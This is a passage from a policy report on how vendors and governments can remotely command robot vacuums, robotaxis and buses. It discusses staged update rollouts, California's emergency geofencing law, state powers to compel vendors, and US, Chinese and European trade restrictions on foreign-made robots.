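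Chinese regulators have moved towards this compromise since the Wuhan outage. A national safety standard for highly automated vehicles was nearly final in June 2026. According to 数智研究社, the draft required a car to use its own systems to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance. TechNode reports that the government has since published the final text, which also covers remote assistance and takes effect in July 2027.

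Some cities have added their own rules, which the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) summarises. Jiangmen, in the south, requires backup systems that can bring a car to a minimal-risk state if communication fails. In Shanghai, if a testing or demonstration car with no safety officer on board can't continue, the company has 15 minutes to send someone to it. Shanghai also requires one remote safety officer for each of these cars, or one for every three with special approval. At one officer for every three cars, the 829 cars in San Francisco's blackout would have needed 277 remote officers.

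A bus company or robotaxi operator could check the default behaviour without the vendor's help by cutting one vehicle's mobile connection at various speeds on a closed track and watching where it stops. This is much easier than testing for a remote stop command. However, testing one vehicle won't show what happens when a hundred try to pull over on the same stretch of road.

### How a staged rollout limits the damage

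Unlike a blackout, an update reaches each machine at a time the vendor chooses. In a staged rollout, the vendor sends the update to a small share of the fleet, pauses to look for faults, and continues only if it finds none.

Take a fleet of one million robots and a vendor that can update 100,000 an hour. The update contains a fault, and the vendor notices and halts the release after two hours. Without stages, the faulty software has by then reached

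100,000 × 2 = 200,000 robots.

Now suppose the vendor first updates 1% of the fleet and waits a day. The first stage contains

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 robots,

and the vendor notices the fault during the pause, so the number stays there. The difference matters most if the update leaves robots unable to start, because someone then has to repair each by hand. If a technician can visit eight homes a day, 10,000 robots take 1,250 working days and 200,000 take 25,000.

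Releasing the update in stages takes about 34 hours instead of ten. Nobody will mind the delay for a new cleaning pattern. But if the update closes a security hole, 990,000 robots stay exposed for an extra day, during which attackers can compare the old and new software to find the hole. Vendors may therefore shorten the pause for urgent patches, though patches written in a hurry are also more likely to contain mistakes.

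A pause helps only if it lasts longer than the vendor takes to notice a fault. FCA opened its investigation four days after the Jeep release. If the vendor in the example had taken as long, the one-day pause would have ended before the vendor noticed the fault, and all one million robots would have had the faulty software before the end of the second day.

The first stage must also be large enough for a fault to stand out. FCA's 235 records of possible trouble equal roughly 1% of the number of recalled Wranglers, though the records covered all markets and one owner may appear more than once. A first stage of 1% would have contained about 242 Wranglers. At the same rate, FCA would have had two or three records after four days, which busy support staff could easily overlook. A vendor with a small fleet needs to update a larger share in the first stage or use telemetry that reports resets automatically.

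For rarer faults the arithmetic is less forgiving. If a fault strikes a fraction p of machines at random, the chance that a first stage of n machines shows no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one in 10,000 robots and the first stage includes 10,000 robots, the chance of missing it is about 37%. Such a fault would affect only about 100 robots in the full fleet, so missing it may be tolerable in a robot vacuum, though not in a car. Faults that depend on circumstances are more worrying. A first stage limited to robots in warm countries won't reveal a fault that appears only in freezing weather, and millions of machines may be exposed to frost for the first time in the same week.

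Accidents are no longer a good guide to attacks here, because an attacker can hide the fault. The Jeep's fault began to show on the day of the release because nobody was trying to hide it. Someone who tampers with an update can make the software behave normally for a month, pass every stage, and act on a chosen date. The attacker can get around a longer pause by choosing a later date. The attacker can also make the software block further updates, which would prevent a quick remote repair like the one FCA made within a week.

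Releasing updates in stages does not slow down remote commands, unless the vendor has built a similar limit into its command system. Such a limit can delay urgent commands. When Waymo told its cars to park during the blackout, sending the order to 1% of them and waiting a day would have been useless.

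## What governments can order vendors or fleets to do

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo itself decided to park its cars. A government can bring about the same result in four ways: set up its own channel for directing a fleet, publicly order the vendor to change what its machines do, make a secret legal demand, or phone the chief executive. The method affects who checks the demand before the machines respond and whether their owners hear about it.

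### California's messages to driverless cars

California has come closest to giving government a channel for commanding these machines. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), has let emergency officials send an *emergency geofencing message* to the manufacturer of a driverless fleet. The message directs the cars to leave or avoid a specified location, and the manufacturer has two minutes to pass the direction on to its fleet. The section covers only vehicles that run on public roads without a human operator on board, so it does not apply to household robots.

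The manufacturer's servers send the command, so the official never connects to a car. The manufacturer's staff could in principle refuse and answer to the regulator later. But two minutes is barely enough time to check that a message is genuine, and far too little to debate whether the order is sensible. A manufacturer will probably have to automate the step or treat every message as correct.

Dispatchers, police officers, first responders and other officials can send a message telling cars to stay away from an area during an emergency. An emergency is a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. No judge or senior officer has to approve the message first. The sender must state how long the cars should stay away, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and can extend that time. The section sets no upper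 limit on the time or the size of the area, and it doesn't forbid the manufacturer to disclose a message.

The section also does not specify how a manufacturer should verify that an official is real. Officials may send messages by any "commonly available communication methods", which could mean a phone call or an email. When an official asks to start using the system, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, which could include a secret code. Without a check like this, anyone who can impersonate a dispatcher could clear a street of robotaxis, or keep them away from people trying to leave a dangerous area.

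Officials have more power over a single car. The manufacturer must run an emergency phone line and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Each car also needs a voice link for officials standing next to it. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that federal law may override the voice-link requirement, because the national road-safety regulator oversees vehicle design.

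Draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, kept an area closed until the agency that had closed it reopened it. Under the statute, a message closing an area expires automatically unless an official extends it. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected that the draft rules would make dispatchers and first responders spend time cancelling old messages. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department accepted this criticism and adopted the statute's version. The change also limits the harm from a mistaken or forged message, which now expires even if nobody notices it.

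The manufacturer has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave, but the limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to do so. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026) wrongly states that the cars have to clear the area within 120 seconds, but it correctly points out that a car surrounded by other cars can't leave, whatever its instructions. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect. An order to leave would not have cleared the way for them.

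Nobody had sent a geofencing message under the new law by late July, according to Live in the Future. The article is weak evidence, since it has no named author and some of its dates don't agree. But the claim is plausible, because even if an official had asked to join the system on the day the law took effect, the manufacturer would have had until mid-August to provide the details.

San Francisco had tried similar messages before any law required companies to obey them. On 8 June 2025 the city sent driverless-car companies several messages telling them to avoid an area. Dispatchers then had to call Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. During the blackout that December, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. about a fire. A Waymo then blocked one of the crews there. Dispatchers called the company at 5:43 to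 have the car moved, and a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes later.

In these two documented episodes, a government tried to steer a commercial fleet through its vendor, and neither attempt worked well. The new law gives such messages legal force, but the company still has to read them and act. California has since added fines, which apply when a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026) in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

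Other states may get a similar system. In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill that would give officials a process for closing areas to driverless cars during emergencies, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). The bill would also have the national road-safety regulator write emergency standards. Waymo said it supported standard procedures for working with first responders. The bill offered no money for training, which Mullin acknowledged was an obstacle.

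### Public orders and permits

A regulator can also restrict a vendor's permission to operate. On 17 November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV did not need access to the cars, because Waymo had to change where they would go or risk losing its business in the state.

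The ban's effect spread beyond California. Waymo had been driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. After the ban, it paused freeway driving in all five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The California DMV has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin. A company with one fleet and one set of software may find it easier, or safer for its reputation, to apply a local order everywhere.

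The vendor and the public know about such an order. The vendor can contest it, journalists can ask what prompted it, and passengers can see that their route has changed. Those protections matter, even though the DMV did not have to consult passengers.

Household robots don't need an operating permit, so a regulator has less to withdraw. The FCC's listing of foreign-made robots, for example, does not shut down robots already in people's homes. To do that, a government would need the vendor's help.

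### Requests without legal force

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has little authority over driverless cars in the city. During the blackout he texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, five times in three hours and spoke to her by phone. Two days later he told reporters that he had asked Waymo to "get the cars off the road immediately" and that the company had complied.

It is unclear whether Mayor Lurie's request caused the suspension. Waymo suspended service nine minutes after his text about the blocked fire truck, which would have been a very fast response. Texts obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, whose story Mass Transit republished, suggest that nobody told him about the suspension at the time. At 8:24 p.m., after the phone call, he was still asking whether the cars were completely off the roads. Waymo may have acted for its own reasons and let him take some of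 the credit.

Something similar had happened in June 2025. According to the city, the messages and hotline calls failed that day, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. An informal request can work better than an official channel, but nobody reviews it in advance, and the public learns of it only if one side discloses it or a newspaper obtains the texts.

It can also be unclear whether a government asked for anything. That same month, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, vandals damaged five Waymos and the company stopped serving the city centre. A Waymo spokesperson said the company was receiving guidance from the police. LAist's *Waymo is avoiding downtown LA after its taxis were vandalized* reports that a police spokesperson, when asked, said the department had no information about the vehicles and had seen the fires on television. Waymo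 had an obvious commercial reason to protect its cars, but a government might also want to keep robotaxis out of part of a city during a protest. Outsiders could not tell from the cars' behaviour who had made the decision.

Some arrangements are more routine. A lieutenant in the Austin police told PERF, an American police research group, that his department had worked to set up geofences for driverless cars, mainly around critical infrastructure. These geofences may be sensible, but they can remain in a fleet's map after the reason for them has gone, and passengers see only that the car won't enter the area.

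### China's National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the foreign law that comes up most often in arguments about Chinese robots and vehicles. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help.

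These articles would easily cover a demand for telemetry, such as a floor plan, a camera image or the location of a bus, because intelligence work usually produces information. They cover an order to stop the bus less clearly. Article 2 says intelligence work is meant to inform major state decisions and help counter threats to national security. An agency might stretch the second purpose to cover sabotage in a crisis, but the text does not mention disabling equipment. China could also use other laws, such as its Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies that run networks to give technical support to police and state security agencies protecting national security. That duty is not limited to handing over data.

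The National Intelligence Law does not require a court to approve a request. Article 26 provides for supervision inside the agencies, and Article 27 lets people and organisations report officials who exceed their powers. A company that warned its customers would risk punishment under Article 29, which allows up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution, for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work.

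Lawyers disagree about how much these duties matter outside China. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun prepared a declaration for the telecoms company Huawei, which submitted it to the FCC. The firm argued that Chinese law did not empower the government to make manufacturers install backdoors, and that the duties did not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries outside China. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued in a 2019 reply that a company's ability to refuse depends little on the wording of one statute, because the Chinese state has many other ways to pressure it and no independent court would reliably protect it.

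Clarke's argument is stronger for predicting what a company would do under pressure, but it is about power and doesn't show that anyone has issued such an order. It applies equally to informal and legal requests. American officials used similar reasoning about legal and political control when they restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

The dispute over foreign subsidiaries may matter less for robots than it seems. If the message broker and the signing key are at the head office in China, the Chinese government need only order the head office to send a command, which will reach a robot in Oslo as usual. The subsidiary's legal position matters only if its own staff hold the key or must approve commands, and can refuse without asking the head office.

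### The order that Apple write software for the FBI

A US court has ordered a company to do something very close to sending a targeted update. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search one attacker's work iPhone but didn't know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to make it possible to try passcodes without triggering the phone's automatic erasure, to enter them electronically instead of by hand, and to avoid the delays that the phone's software added between guesses. The order suggested that Apple write and sign a special software file tied to that phone's unique identifier so that it would not run on any other.

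A vendor can update a single robot through these same steps. The FBI could not carry them out alone because the phone would reject software without Apple's signature.

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had upheld an order making a phone company help with surveillance. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden would be and whether the government needed the help. Apple objected that earlier orders like that one had not made a company create a product it didn't want to exist. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and warned that other agencies would soon ask for the same. The government answered that the request concerned one phone and that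 the county, which owned it, had agreed to the search.

No court settled the question. The day before a hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had offered another way to get into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and the judge withdrew the order. In a separate case in Brooklyn, magistrate judge James Orenstein had refused to make Apple unlock a different phone, finding that the All Writs Act did not authorize such an order, but neither his ruling nor the withdrawn order binds other courts.

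The same legal argument could cover a command to a robot if it helped carry out a search warrant. Police might want a home robot to keep its camera running, or to stay still so that it doesn't overwrite its memory. An order to stop every robot of one brand would be much harder to justify, because the shutdown would have to serve an existing case. A judge reviews the request before issuing an order, but the vendor may not get to argue against it until afterwards. Apple was free to publish the order it received and did so at once. In other cases, American courts can seal the papers and forbid a company to tell its customer.

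In a less famous case from 2003, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on secret orders that had made the operator of an in-car assistance service help the FBI listen to conversations in a suspect's car through the service's emergency-call microphone. The law allowed such surveillance only with a minimum of interference. The judges sided with the operator, two to one, because the driver couldn't use the service, including its emergency button, while the FBI was listening. The ruling therefore left room for such orders when a system can listen without interrupting its other functions, as a modern robot might.

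### British notices

In Britain, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a telecommunications operator a *technical capability notice*, which requires the company to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. Using these abilities against a person requires a separate authorisation.

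A robot vendor might count as a telecommunications operator, because the Act's definition of a communication includes signals "for the actuation or control of any apparatus", which describes a stop command well. Courts have not tested whether a vacuum maker's message broker is a telecommunications service, but the wording gives the government a reasonable argument. Notices can also go to companies outside the United Kingdom.

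Even so, a technical capability notice is a poor basis for ordering a robot to stop, because the warrants it supports are for obtaining communications and other information, including by interfering with a device. A minister could try to use one to make a vendor keep the ability to install listening software on a named person's robot. Section 252 of the same Act looks more useful for a shutdown. It covers *national security notices*, which can require an operator to take steps that a minister considers necessary for national security, including conduct to deal with an emergency. Those steps might include stopping a fleet that an attacker had taken over.

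A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve both types of notice. The company can ask the minister to review a notice, and the minister must then consult a commissioner and a technical board. This is more scrutiny than a geofencing message gets in California, as one would expect, because the power works over months instead of minutes. But the company may not reveal that a notice exists without the minister's permission.

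Apple's experience shows how hard it is to keep such an order secret when it goes to a large company. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple soon withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users, without confirming the order. In April the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints rejected the government's attempt to keep even the basic facts of Apple's legal challenge secret. A small robot vendor would have less money for lawyers, and fewer journalists would notice if it quietly weakened a product.

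### Documented uses and the limits of silence

Governments have used vendors' links to vehicles. San Francisco tried to move robotaxis by sending messages, and the FBI listened through a car's assistance service. American police can ask General Motors' OnStar service to slow a stolen car during a pursuit. The owner has reported the theft and wants the car back, so the command resembles the remote locking of the farm machinery stolen from Melitopol.

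The known shutdowns of household robots have explanations other than government orders. Amazon discontinued a product line, and Embodied ran out of money. The owner of the iLife vacuum suspected the manufacturer rather than a government. These cases don't rule out a secret government order to another vendor.

How much reassurance silence offers depends on how likely such an order would be to come to light. Call that probability *q*. If the only thing known is that no case has surfaced, then

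odds that it happened, given silence = earlier odds × (1 − *q*).

Secrecy makes a lack of reports much weaker evidence about one robot than about a fleet. If a state stopped every vacuum of one brand on the same morning, owners would notice and *q* might be 0.9, so a lack of reports would cut the odds to a tenth of what they were. If a state stopped a single vacuum, the owner would probably blame the battery. With *q* at 0.05, a lack of reports would leave the odds almost unchanged. These values are illustrative, but the difference between them is realistic.

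Even a visible shutdown may never be traced to a government. A state that wanted to hide its order could let the vendor blame a failed update or say nothing, as Baidu did for months about the stoppage in Wuhan.

The known cases also give a distorted picture of which governments make such demands. Apple could fight an order in open court, and the car-assistance company could appeal a secret one, although the published ruling calls it only "the Company". A Chinese vendor would have no comparable way to publicly challenge an intelligence agency's demand. There may therefore be more known cases from the United States and Britain only because companies there have more ways to object.

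## National-security reviews, import bans and export controls

Governments can rarely prove that a foreign state has secretly given orders to a robot maker. Several have restricted machines or companies without such proof, because of what another state could make them do. The United States has gone furthest, with one rule for cars and another for robots.

### The American rule on connected cars

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule on connected vehicles with ties to China or Russia. It acted under a 2019 executive order on information technology from "foreign adversaries". The department can block a transaction if a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier and the transaction creates an undue risk of sabotage or another unacceptable risk to national security. It doesn't have to show that anyone has sabotaged a car.

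The rule covers two systems in a car. The *vehicle connectivity system* handles radio communication above 450 megahertz, which includes mobile-phone, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links. The *automated driving system* can do all of the driving in at least some conditions. From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell cars whose software for either system comes from a supplier with ties to China or Russia. From model year 2030, they may not import connectivity hardware from such suppliers either. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell any connected car in the United States from model year 2027 without Commerce's permission, even one they build there.

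Under one exemption, software that a Chinese or Russian supplier finished before 17 March 2026 can still be used in new cars, provided that no company with Chinese or Russian ties maintains or alters it afterwards. The exemption shows that the department was worried about such companies' continuing power to change the software.

The published case for the rule was based on what connected systems make possible and on the Chinese government's legal power over Chinese companies. When Commerce opened its inquiry in February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked Americans to imagine someone in Beijing disabling huge numbers of Chinese cars on American roads at once. Very few Chinese-brand cars were on those roads at the time, so she was warning about a future risk.

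The rule leaves out vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Commerce has said it intends to deal with commercial vehicles separately, according to Sidley Austin's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). A full-size electric city bus weighs more than twice the limit, so the rule does not cover the kind of bus Ruter tested in Norway. A 2019 law restricts the use of federal transit money to buy buses from Chinese-owned makers, but private companies can still buy them with their own money.

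### How robots got onto the Covered List

On 27 July 2026, a group of security agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a formal national security determination about robots made abroad. The next day, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List.

Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, equipment belongs on the FCC's list if it poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to the security and safety of Americans. Security agencies, not the FCC, make that judgement, and the law then requires the commission to list the equipment, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). The robot listing took effect immediately, whereas the Commerce Department gave carmakers years to find new suppliers.

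The list originally named companies, such as the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei in 2021. On 22 December 2025 the FCC also began listing whole categories of product by where they are made, starting with drones. It added consumer routers on 23 March 2026. On the day it listed robots, it also listed power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

The determination defines an advanced robotic device as a mechanical, mobile machine that meets four conditions:

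1. It can move or navigate on the ground, or avoid obstacles there.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands or its own sensors.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock.
4. It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection capable of at least 200 kilobits a second in either direction, and software that controls its navigation, movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

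The definition covers software that runs on the robot or elsewhere, and it expressly includes AI model weights. A robot whose neural network runs on the vendor's servers therefore also counts.

The FCC confirmed in its FAQ that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet these conditions, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Most connected vacuums will qualify, since they usually weigh more than 2 kg even without the dock. Consumer Reports also includes toys that can move around a room. The 200-kilobit threshold applies to the connection's capacity, not the amount of data the robot sends, and an ordinary Wi-Fi chip far exceeds it.

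A vacuum with no network connection falls outside the definition, even if every part comes from China. In *准入式贸易管控*, the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) suggests that makers could lower a product's weight or connection speed, or leave out the network component, but warns against sham changes made just to escape the list. The listing could therefore encourage makers of simple vacuums to build models that nobody can command remotely.

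The definition excludes rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices, industrial arms that are fixed in place, and connected road vehicles of any weight. A heavy electric bus is therefore exempt from the robot listing because it is a road vehicle, and from the Commerce rule because it is too heavy. In August the FCC added that guided warehouse vehicles may be covered even if they only follow set paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

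### What makes a robot "foreign-produced"

The determination borrows its test from the Buy American Act, a law about government purchasing. A robot is foreign-produced unless a company manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. If a vacuum's parts cost $200, more than

$200 × 0.65 = $130

must come from American suppliers. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029, according to both Sidley Austin and Crowell & Moring. K&L Gates gives 70%, which seems to be a mistake, since Sidley Austin cites the regulation that sets the higher figure.

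Components from allied countries count as foreign. A robot from Germany or Japan therefore faces the same ban as one from China.

It is unclear how strict the test will be for consumer products. Government purchasing rules waive the component requirement for many goods already on sale to the public. Han Kun points out that the FCC has not explained whether this waiver carries over. If it does, a company could assemble a household robot in the United States mostly from Chinese parts and sell it as a domestic product.

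The test is also a poor guide to who can command a robot. The router entry covered devices designed or developed abroad, but the robot entry depends only on where the robot is manufactured and what its components cost. A robot built in Texas from American parts is not on the list, even if its message broker and signing key are in Shenzhen. A robot built in Norway is on the list even if its servers and keys stay in Norway.

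A maker can also lie about where it builds its products. A week before the robot listing, the FCC moved to revoke its authorisation of drone equipment from Odyssey Robot, a company registered in Delaware. Odyssey had told the FCC that it developed and made its products in California and that a Texas company, eTak, assembled them. A security researcher disputed this, and eTak denied having any business with Odyssey. The test reports in Odyssey's application showed that the testing had taken place in China, but the FCC looked closely only after it had authorised the equipment. Han Kun expects similar scrutiny of robots.

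### Approval by the Department of War

A company can ask for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval, for a robot or a class of robots. Only the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, can grant one for robots. The Department of Homeland Security can also grant them for drones, routers and inverters. Companies must apply by 1 January 2028.

According to Allen, Egan and colleagues in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, the application must list the company's directors and any owners with 5% or more, any support from foreign governments, every component and its country of origin, and suppliers that the maker could not replace. It must also give the origin of the robot's software and the organisation responsible for updating it, which both bear directly on remote control. If the answers are truthful, the department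 could find out who is able to change a robot after the sale.

Much of the application concerns factories. The company must submit a plan with dates for manufacturing in the United States, covering investment, hiring and added floor space, and report its progress every quarter. According to Steptoe, the department will weigh the applicant's commitment to American manufacturing alongside security risks and the resilience of its supply chain. Han Kun considers the process closer to a manufacturing pledge than to a technical security review.

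Some critics think the measure is more about protecting the market than about security, according to IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*. The application gives them some support, because a company could protect its command servers very well and still be refused for having no plan for an American factory. But the determination openly lists dependence on foreign supply as one of its two reasons, and questions about factories are relevant to that. They are not relevant to the other reason, cybersecurity, because moving assembly to the United States does not change who holds the signing key.

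When Allen and colleagues wrote, the department had granted 17 approvals for routers in three months but had not yet approved any robots. The FCC has since given the American chipmaker Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

### Robots already sold stay within reach

The Covered List affects only new models. Before a company can import or sell most electronic devices in the United States, the FCC must authorise each model. Listed equipment can't get a new authorisation, but models that already have one keep it. Shops can continue to import and sell those models, and owners can continue to use them (FCC, 2026). The number of foreign-made robots in American homes can therefore keep growing, as long as vendors sell designs that the FCC authorised before 28 July 2026.

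The listing does not restrict the federal government's own purchases either. The House of Representatives' annual defence bill targeted humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC adds foreign produced robotics power inverters to covered list* (2026).

Under rules that took effect in December 2025, a company may not make even minor modifications to listed equipment that the FCC has already authorised. This would have ruled out security patches for the robots. On the day of the listing, the commission suspended the ban until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers, according to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026). In May, it had extended similar permission for drones and routers to the same date. Hardware changes are still prohibited.

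The permission covers two classes of modification. Makers don't have to report Class I changes, which don't worsen the device's radio performance. They must report Class II changes, which worsen the performance but keep it within legal limits. These classes make sense for a regulator whose traditional job is to prevent interference. But an update that changed how a robot moved its arms, or which commands it accepted, wouldn't normally affect radio performance, so the maker could send it without filing anything. The FCC would have no routine opportunity to check whether the update reduced harm to consumers.

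Vendors therefore keep their access to the robots they have already sold. The determination named remote disruption and reliance on insecure over-the-air updates among its concerns, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Letting the updates continue was still the better choice, because a ban on patches would have left known flaws open to any intruder. A vendor under orders from a hostile state could have ignored the ban, since the robot checks whether an update has a valid signature but not whether the FCC permits it. The restriction on changes never applied to remote commands, because they don't modify the device.

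If the FCC lets the permission lapse in 2029, vendors may no longer be allowed to repair robots, and owners would then lose protection against intruders. The lapse would not protect owners from the vendors, who would still be able to stop the robots.

### China's export controls on legged robots

China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the FCC's measures and responded with countermeasures, including its first national-security investigation into foreign trade, according to Han Kun. On 30 November 2026, the ministry and the customs administration issued *Announcement No. 63* (2026), under which exporters will need a licence from 29 December to export certain legged robots, and related parts, software and technology, from China.

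A robot needs a licence if it reaches any one of these limits:

| Property | Robot with feet | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works stably in heat or cold | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Communication | Radio-station or satellite link | Radio-station or satellite link |
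| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Unitree advertises a top speed of more than 6 metres a second (21.6 km/h) for its B2 robot dog, so the B2 will need a licence. Vacuums and mowers on ordinary wheels will not need one. Most humanoids will not either, because the announcement exempts robots with one or two legs unless someone can join them together into a controlled machine.

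The announcement also covers *integrated joints*, units that combine a motor, gears, sensor and drive electronics. A joint needs a licence if it is specially designed for one of the controlled robots, delivers more than 200 newton-metres of torque, and delivers more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its weight.

The controls on software and technology have no such performance limits. They cover operating systems, simulators, cloud platforms and training systems specially designed for any type of legged robot, including humanoids. They also cover ten fields of technology, such as dexterous hands, motion control and the coordination of robot swarms, but exempt motion control used in basic research. An exporter whose product comes close to a limit must state the product's exact specifications on the customs form. If customs officials doubt the figures, they will hold the goods until they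 have an answer.

A ministry spokesperson said the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The spokesperson called the controls normal international practice and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. The stated reasons do not include remote access to robots abroad, and although the controls limit who can obtain capable machines, they do not restrict who can command them afterwards. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell after the announcement.

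The software controls could still affect the link between a vendor and its robots. An update that Unitree sends from China to a humanoid in Europe may contain a new version of the robot's operating system. The announcement doesn't specify whether such an update counts as an export. If it does, Unitree may need a licence to fix a security flaw, and Chinese officials could legally delay the fix or ask what it contains. Owners abroad will have to wait for the ministry to clarify this or for a first case to test it.

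### Measures against high-risk suppliers in Britain and Europe

British law focuses on the supplier, wherever its factories are. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, a minister can designate a company as a high-risk vendor and order telecoms operators to limit or remove its equipment. The government used this power against Huawei, whose equipment must be out of Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Act applies to public telecoms networks, so a minister could not use it to order the removal of robot vacuums from homes or buses from depots.

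Two other British laws apply more directly to robots and buses. The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers exclude a supplier from public contracts on national-security grounds, which could affect a bus tender. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of a company or attach conditions to it. Buyers must notify the government of certain deals in sensitive sectors, including advanced robotics.

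The European Union also developed its approach for 5G. In a joint risk assessment in 2019, its member states looked at whether a government outside the EU could interfere with a supplier. They considered the supplier's ownership and ties to that government, the country's laws and democratic checks, and other ways the government could put pressure on the supplier. In 2020 the EU advised member states to restrict high-risk suppliers but left the decisions to them. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules that would extend this approach beyond phone networks to other critical sectors.

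These factors correspond more closely to the danger of a foreign order than the American robot test does. A Chinese company would not escape such a European review by opening a factory in Hungary, because the Chinese government could still put pressure on its head office. But officials have to predict how a foreign state might behave, and a company has little chance of disproving the prediction.

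### The sale of iRobot

Who buys a robot's maker can also matter more than where the robot came from. iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan to transfer the business to Picea, a company in Shenzhen, China, that was already its main contract manufacturer and lender. Picea would then control the company that ran the servers for Roombas already in people's homes.

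The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, which neither the Commerce rule nor the Covered List deals with. It examines whether the buyer is a threat, what weaknesses the business would expose, and what the consequences could be for national security. The committee can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell the business.

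For a robot vendor, useful conditions would cover where the command servers are, who can log in to them, and who holds the signing key. But the committee keeps its reviews confidential, so Roomba owners can't normally find out whether it examined a deal or what it required.

### The evidence behind the restrictions

The robot determination cites real security failures. K&L Gates identifies three, which match cases researchers had already disclosed: the flaw on DJI's servers, the Bluetooth takeover of Unitree robots, and the tunnel in the Go1 robot dog.

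All three cases are good evidence that outsiders could get into foreign-made robots, but weaker evidence for a ban based on where a robot is made. The DJI flaw came from poor access control, and the American company SharkNinja had the same kind of fault in its vacuums' cloud service. None of the cases involved a vendor caught abusing its access, or a government ordering it to.

The fear that Beijing will order vendors to stop their machines is an inference from Chinese law and politics. Chinese law obliges companies to help intelligence agencies, and Chinese courts are unlikely to protect a company that refuses. Many vendors can also reach their machines remotely. It is reasonable to conclude that Beijing could get a vendor to send a stop command if it wanted to badly enough. It is much harder to judge how likely Beijing is to want this, and the flaws that researchers found are not evidence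 either way.

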